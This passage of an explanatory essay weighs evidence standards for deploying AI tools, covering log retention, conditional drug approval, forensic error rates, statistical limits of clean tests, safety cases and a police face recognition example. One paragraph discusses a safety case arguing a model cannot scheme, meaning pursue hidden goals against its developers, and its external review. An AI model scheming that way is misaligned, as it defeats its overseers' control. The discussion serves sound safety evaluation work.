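Keeping every log for decades would put patients' privacy at risk. A hospital with 100,000 recorded visits a year would hold a million private conversations after ten years. If one visit in 1,000 led to a serious error, 999,000 of those recordings would be of no use to the patients in them. Criminals could steal the recordings, and police or insurers might ask for them. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from the patients and published some of their therapy notes.

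EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where that law provides otherwise. People like Nick also have good reason to want records of their arrest destroyed, even though those records may be the best evidence of what the software did.

As a compromise, the institution can seal the logs by encrypting them and giving the key to an independent body such as a court. That body opens a record only for the person concerned, a court case or an approved look-back review, and registers each opening. Sealing reduces casual access and makes theft less harmful, but a future government could widen the list of permitted uses. There seem to be no published long-term trials of sealed AI logs.

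Institutions can also keep some parts of a record longer than others. The output, model version and list of recipients take up little space and usually reveal less than a recording. A hospital could keep these for decades, delete most recordings after a few months, and seal a random 1% for later audits. With 100,000 visits a year, that would leave 1,000 recordings a year, enough to estimate how often common errors occur. But a patient whose recording had been deleted could not use it to prove that the note was wrong.

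Another option is to give people their own copy of the record, to keep for as long as they choose. The police could give a defendant the full record of a face recognition search along with the other evidence, and a clinic could offer patients the recording of their visit. This would not help someone who loses the copy, or a patient who has no reason to check the note from the visit until years later.

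## What evidence is enough before deployment?

An institution must decide whether to use an AI tool, often years before anyone can know the outcomes that matter most. Researchers and regulators have proposed four standards: wait for those outcomes, approve the tool on condition that someone collects data on them, accept error rates measured on realistic cases, or accept a written safety argument backed by monitoring.

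### Waiting for outcomes

Mondal and Bhardwaj come closest to the first standard. They want evaluators to judge generative AI by how it changes what people can do over time, including what they can do without the tool after using it for a while. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* takes a similar position. The best argument for waiting is that early measurements have misled experts before, as when heart drugs suppressed extra beats but killed patients.

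The main objection to requiring long-term outcome data before deployment is that the data come from use. If nobody may use a tool until its ten-year outcomes are known, those outcomes will never be collected, and the developer will have replaced the tool long before ten years pass. Rare outcomes also take a great deal of use to measure. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in severe crashes between self-driving cars and human drivers.

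A small trial can collect outcomes before general release if the tool changes slowly and what it predicts would happen fairly soon. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years and its formula hardly changed, so the Dutch probation service could have run its own version in the background for two years and checked the results before putting any score in a report. If a language model gets a new version every six months and its harms take a decade to appear, requiring outcome data before release would effectively ban it.

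### Conditional approval of drugs

Since 1992, the FDA has given conditional approvals through its accelerated approval programme, which grew out of the HIV crisis. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on a surrogate outcome makes a real benefit reasonably likely. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. For *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and experts, and found that these groups still largely support the arrangement.

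*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang et al., 2025) followed all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022.

| Status in August 2024 | Approvals | Share | Median time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 102 | 61% | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 18% | 3.8 years |
| Undecided | 34 | 20% | – |

Full approval did not always mean that patients lived longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival gain. A separate study looked at 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Of these, 29 received full approval, 10 were withdrawn and 7 were still open, according to Mauro (2024). Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reported that only 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life. That is 20 of the 46, so at least nine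 received full approval without such proof. Some of those drugs may still work. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which hides part of its effect on survival. But *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes that critics also complain that some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate.

Many confirmatory trials were late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that in 2022 government inspectors found 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 of which had missed their original completion date. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that, more recently, 18 of 67 unconfirmed US cancer drugs (27%) were past their deadline. A failed trial did not always end sales quickly. The maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, contested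 the FDA's decision and kept the drug on the market for another 30 months.

This record supports the main objection to conditional approval, that the promised evidence may come late or never while people continue to bear the risk. The usual reply is to make the conditions stricter. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs. When the maker of another drug, Pepaxto, contested its withdrawal under the new rules, the process took only seven months. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials had started by the time of approval reached full approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Companies may start trials earlier for their most promising drugs, so the early start probably explains only part of the difference.

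An AI regulator has another reason to insist that follow-up start early, because it gets harder to find people to compare with as a product spreads. Fewer patients join a drug trial once they can get the drug outside it. Similarly, once every court in a country uses a risk score, there is no one left to compare with. The follow-up should also continue when the developer updates or retires the product. Otherwise, the developer could escape a ten-year follow-up requirement by releasing a new version in year two.

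### Forensic validation studies

The third standard accepts a tool if it makes few enough errors on realistic cases where the researchers know the truth. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology applied this standard to forensic science. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes the method the council recommended. Researchers give examiners pairs of samples, such as two fingerprints, without telling them which pairs come from the same source, and count the wrong answers.

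Forensic science badly needed measured error rates. People had sometimes claimed a "zero error rate" for fingerprint matching, according to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* cites a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which 79% could not name a source for their estimate of their field's error rate.

In one of the largest validation studies, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. They wrongly matched bullets from different guns in an estimated 0.66% of cases (95% confidence interval, 0.31% to 1.42%) and wrongly excluded bullets from the same gun in 2.87%.

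Critics doubt that such figures apply to ordinary casework. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) points out that the participants are not representative of the profession. It also found that examiners who made unusually many errors left unusually many questions unanswered, so ignoring the gaps could make error rates look far too low. How to calculate the rates is also open to dispute. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) discusses a handwriting study with 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, a rate of 3.1% that rises to 3.6% if "inconclusive" answers are left out.

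Some of the bias may instead have raised the measured error rate, because the firearms examiners faced deliberately difficult comparisons, could not fire the guns again and had no colleague to check their answers. Researchers can fix many of these problems by choosing examiners at random and reporting every unanswered and inconclusive item. Even a flawed study is much better evidence than a claim of infallibility, although an examiner's error rate is only a surrogate for wrongful convictions.

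### How much a clean test can exclude

If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Excluding a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free tests, or 2,995 by the exact formula. If one of 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

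Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this 1983 rule to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model's failure rate is below about 1 in 174. Kaur defends such tests for common failures but rejects them as proof that very rare ones will not happen.

A widely used tool could still do a lot of harm even after passing 3,000 tests without an error. At OxRec's rate of use, showing that errors affect no more than one person a year would take about 130,000 error-free tests.

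A test that finds no failures is also evidence only about failures that someone could recognise on the day. Nobody can mark a chatbot's advice as wrong if the harm depends on what the user does over the next five years.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of estimating the chance that the next case brings a new kind of failure. A classic estimate from the 1950s divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 tests, the chance is about 0.4%. The paper develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. Like the 3/*n* rule, the bound requires somebody to recognise each failure when it happens.

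### Why test cases are rarely independent or representative

Test cases often come in groups. If 3,000 face images come from 120 security cameras, a camera with bad lighting may spoil all 25 of its images. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how similar results are within a group. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 images provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, which raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate.

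People who use a tool also differ in how many errors they make. In the firearms study, 13 of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 clear errors, according to an earlier report, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021). If the researchers had tested only ten of these examiners, chosen at random, there would have been a 45% chance of including none of the 13.

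Tests may also use the wrong mix of cases. Suppose a face recognition program makes errors on 1% of 2,400 clear images and 10% of 600 blurred ones, an overall rate of 2.8%. If half of the images in real police work are blurred, the expected error rate is 5.5%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this kind of reweighting for existing test cases. Reweighting can't account for a kind of case that the test left out. Kaur argues more generally that, without some assumption linking the test cases to real use, even a test with no errors puts no limit on the error rate in real use.

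### Safety arguments and "paper safety"

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a version for AI systems whose outputs are used to draw conclusions about people. An institution using such a system would have to state exactly what it infers from an output, show evidence for that inference, and specify permitted uses, independent review, monitoring and remedies. For example, there may be good evidence that a program can detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, but a clinic needs more evidence before using it to decide on treatment.

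The main advantage of breaking down a risk is that an institution can examine each step between an error and a harm. *R-BED* (2026) divides expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. Suppose an AI scribe records a wrong allergy in one note in 1,000, doctors miss half of these errors, and one in 50 of the missed errors injures a patient. That makes one injury per 100,000 notes. Ruling out a higher rate directly would take 300,000 notes without an injury and years of follow-up, while testing the three steps separately takes far fewer notes. But multiplying the rates works only if each later rate holds for the errors that reach that step. It may not, because the errors that doctors miss may be the most plausible ones, and so the most dangerous.

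Critics fear that safety cases become "paper safety", documents that developers write to justify a decision they have already made. Some evidence supports this worry. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that no more than 10% linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in use. Practice seems little better. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

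*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that developers should build the safety case throughout development, as part of managing risk, rather than write it at the end. Outside review also helps. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers held it to the standard for a real deployment decision. They found that its purpose was unclear, that some of the evidence did not support the main claims, and that tests of behaviour on specific tasks could not establish the absence of a dangerous ability. However, reviewers can't supply evidence of outcomes that nobody has observed.

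### Five ways to test before full release

Testers can run a tool on past cases whose true answers are now known, such as old scans of patients who later developed cancer, or photographs from convictions that DNA evidence overturned. This is the quickest way to study harms that once took decades to discover. However, these cases leave out errors that nobody found, and exonerations probably overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of famous cases and reproduce the answers from them.

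**Planted errors** show whether people catch mistakes. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could put false diagnoses into draft notes, count how many doctors sign them, and remove any that remain before the notes enter patients' records. If doctors miss 30% of the planted errors, they are likely to miss similar real ones too. The test doesn't measure how often they miss kinds of error that nobody planted. Kaur recommends checking the tests themselves in the same way, by first running them on a model known to have the fault. If a test misses a known fault, finding nothing in another model is only weak evidence that the fault is absent.

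In **silent running**, the tool processes live cases alongside the existing process, but staff do not see its output. This could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas within days, if someone had compared the scores with the published formula. The institution can also seal the predictions and compare them years later with outcomes the tool did not influence. Silent running can't show how staff would have reacted to the output, and a lender would still see repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved (the selective labels problem).

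Studies of people and AI together provide some of the missing evidence. Staff decide cases with known answers, some with the tool and some without. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people who had to pick a face from a list produced by passport-screening software. Participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A study that lasts a few days can't show whether staff become less careful, or lose the skill to work without the tool, over several years.

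**Staged randomised release** gives the tool to a few sites at a time, in random order. Of the five methods, it is the only one that can detect late harm from changes in how people work. Detecting late harm can require a large, long study. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, for example, had to follow about 100,000 women for two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. Staged release would still miss very rare harms.

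All of this requires permission to test. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a leading law school that almost signed a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. US federal agencies have less freedom to accept such terms, because the government requires them to test high-impact AI in conditions that reflect real use before deploying it. Ho and colleagues want evaluators to add pilots and randomised trials to such requirements.

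### Comparison with current practice

Defenders of AI tools often argue that a tool only has to be better than the people who do the job now. This is a strong argument, because existing institutions also make hidden errors. If about 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent, it makes little sense to demand perfection from a new tool while holding the current process to no standard.

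A fair comparison between an AI tool and people should test both on the same cases. Institutions know only the human errors that somebody discovered, while a good test reveals all of the tool's errors on the test cases, so comparing the two figures makes the tool look worse than it is. Comparing the tool's results on clean test data with people's results in difficult real cases makes it look better than it is. Since most tools advise people rather than replace them, the comparison should be between the whole process with the tool and the whole process without it.

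The totals can also fail to show who gets hurt. Suppose radiologists miss 80 of 1,000 cancers and a program misses 50, including 40 that the radiologists also miss. Replacing the radiologists would save 40 patients from a missed diagnosis and harm 10 whose cancer a radiologist would have found. That is a clear improvement unless the 10 new errors are much more serious or go undetected much longer.

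Software errors are also more uniform than human ones. A careless probation officer affects only their own cases, while OxRec's faults affected every office in the country for seven years. Such a fault can do more damage before anyone notices it, but it is easier to correct everywhere once found.

### The cost of delay

Waiting for better evidence can also harm people. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2022, early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients, an average of about three and a half months each.

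Whether to wait depends on how likely the tool is to do harm and how soon anyone would find out. Suppose a hospital tool has an 80% chance of preventing 10 serious injuries a year and a 20% chance of causing 30. On average it prevents two a year (8 − 6). If a study reveals the truth after some years and the hospital then stops using a harmful tool, the average becomes eight a year from that point. Over ten years, the expected results are:

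| Policy | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|
| Wait for a two-year study in a small trial | 64 |
| Use the tool now, with a two-year study | 68 |
| Use the tool now, with the study eight years late | 20 |
| Use the tool now, with no study | 20 |

Conditional approval does best here, but only if the study finishes on time. If the chance of harm were 30% instead of 20%, the tool would cause two injuries a year on average until the study ended. Waiting would then prevent 56 injuries, compared with 52 under conditional approval.

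Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder for AI than for many drugs because the harm can appear late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that evidence of a drug's side effects often builds up faster than evidence of its benefits. The reverse is usually true of an AI scribe. Doctors notice the time they save within weeks, while a false diagnosis may take years to hurt anyone, so early results will tend to favour the tool.

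### How long an approval should last

*The Watchtower Imperative* divides human life into six stages and recommends separate tests for users in each, because advice that is harmless to a healthy adult may endanger a child or an older person with failing memory. It combines simulations and expert attacks on the system before release with monitoring afterwards.

Other proposals address how long evidence remains valid. *R-BED* proposes that a change to a system should invalidate only the evidence it affects. A new version of an AI scribe, for example, might invalidate the tests of its accuracy but not a study of how quickly pharmacists notice a wrong prescription. The paper describes this part of its method as untested. Solozobov proposes scoring the quality of the evidence about a system so that fresh data cannot make up for missing outcomes. That work covers delays of one to six months, far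 shorter than those of most harms described here.

The duty to follow up on late harm should probably depend on how long the outputs stay in use, not on how long the supplier sells the product. A medical note may influence treatment for decades after the hospital has replaced the AI scribe that wrote it.

### Face recognition for police leads

Suppose a police force wants to run about 5,000 face recognition searches a year to find suspects. Each of the four standards would require different evidence.

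| Standard | Evidence before general use |
|---|---|
| Wait for outcomes | A limited trial that follows every search to the end of its case, plus DNA tests in a random sample of convictions, with enough time for wrongful convictions to surface |
| Conditional approval | Good early test results, a follow-up study that has already started, and a date on which permission ends unless the results arrive |
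| Measured error rates | Thousands of searches with real camera images and known answers, including many where the offender is not in the database, with police officers choosing from the list |
| Safety argument | Evidence for each barrier between a false match and a conviction, an outside review, and monitoring of arrests and dropped charges |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests many companies' face recognition programs on photographs of known people. In 2019 it found that many programs for comparing two photographs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A police force therefore needs enough test cases for each group, as well as a good average. These tests measure only the program, and White's results suggest that the officer who picks from its list of possible matches may add many errors.

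Suppose the offender is missing from the database in 2,000 of the 5,000 searches, and officers still choose someone in 5% of those. That makes 100 leads a year that point to innocent people. The most important question is how many of them end in an arrest. The force could require independent evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, before any arrest, and rule that a witness picking the same face from a photo line-up doesn't count. It could test the rule by giving detectives 150 realistic mock files that each contain a false lead. If they never ask for an arrest, the 95% upper bound on the share of false leads that end in one is 2%, or two wrongful arrests a year. The real figure could be higher, because detectives are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

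If two people a year were wrongly arrested and one in ten of them pleaded guilty, there would be an average of one wrongful conviction every five years. No pilot would reliably detect so few, and exonerations take about a decade on average. Requiring proof that such convictions do not occur would therefore delay deployment indefinitely, but approving the tool on a good error rate alone would ignore them.

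Conditional approval seems best, with the error-rate tests and the mock files required before deployment. The force should use the tool only for serious crimes, tell every defendant about the search, and keep the full record for at least as long as the conviction stands. It should also use the tool in only a random half of eligible cases, to find out how many crimes the tool helps to solve. If that number is small, there is little reason to accept any wrongful arrests. Permission should end after two years unless an independent body has received the results, and searches should stop automatically if a report is late.
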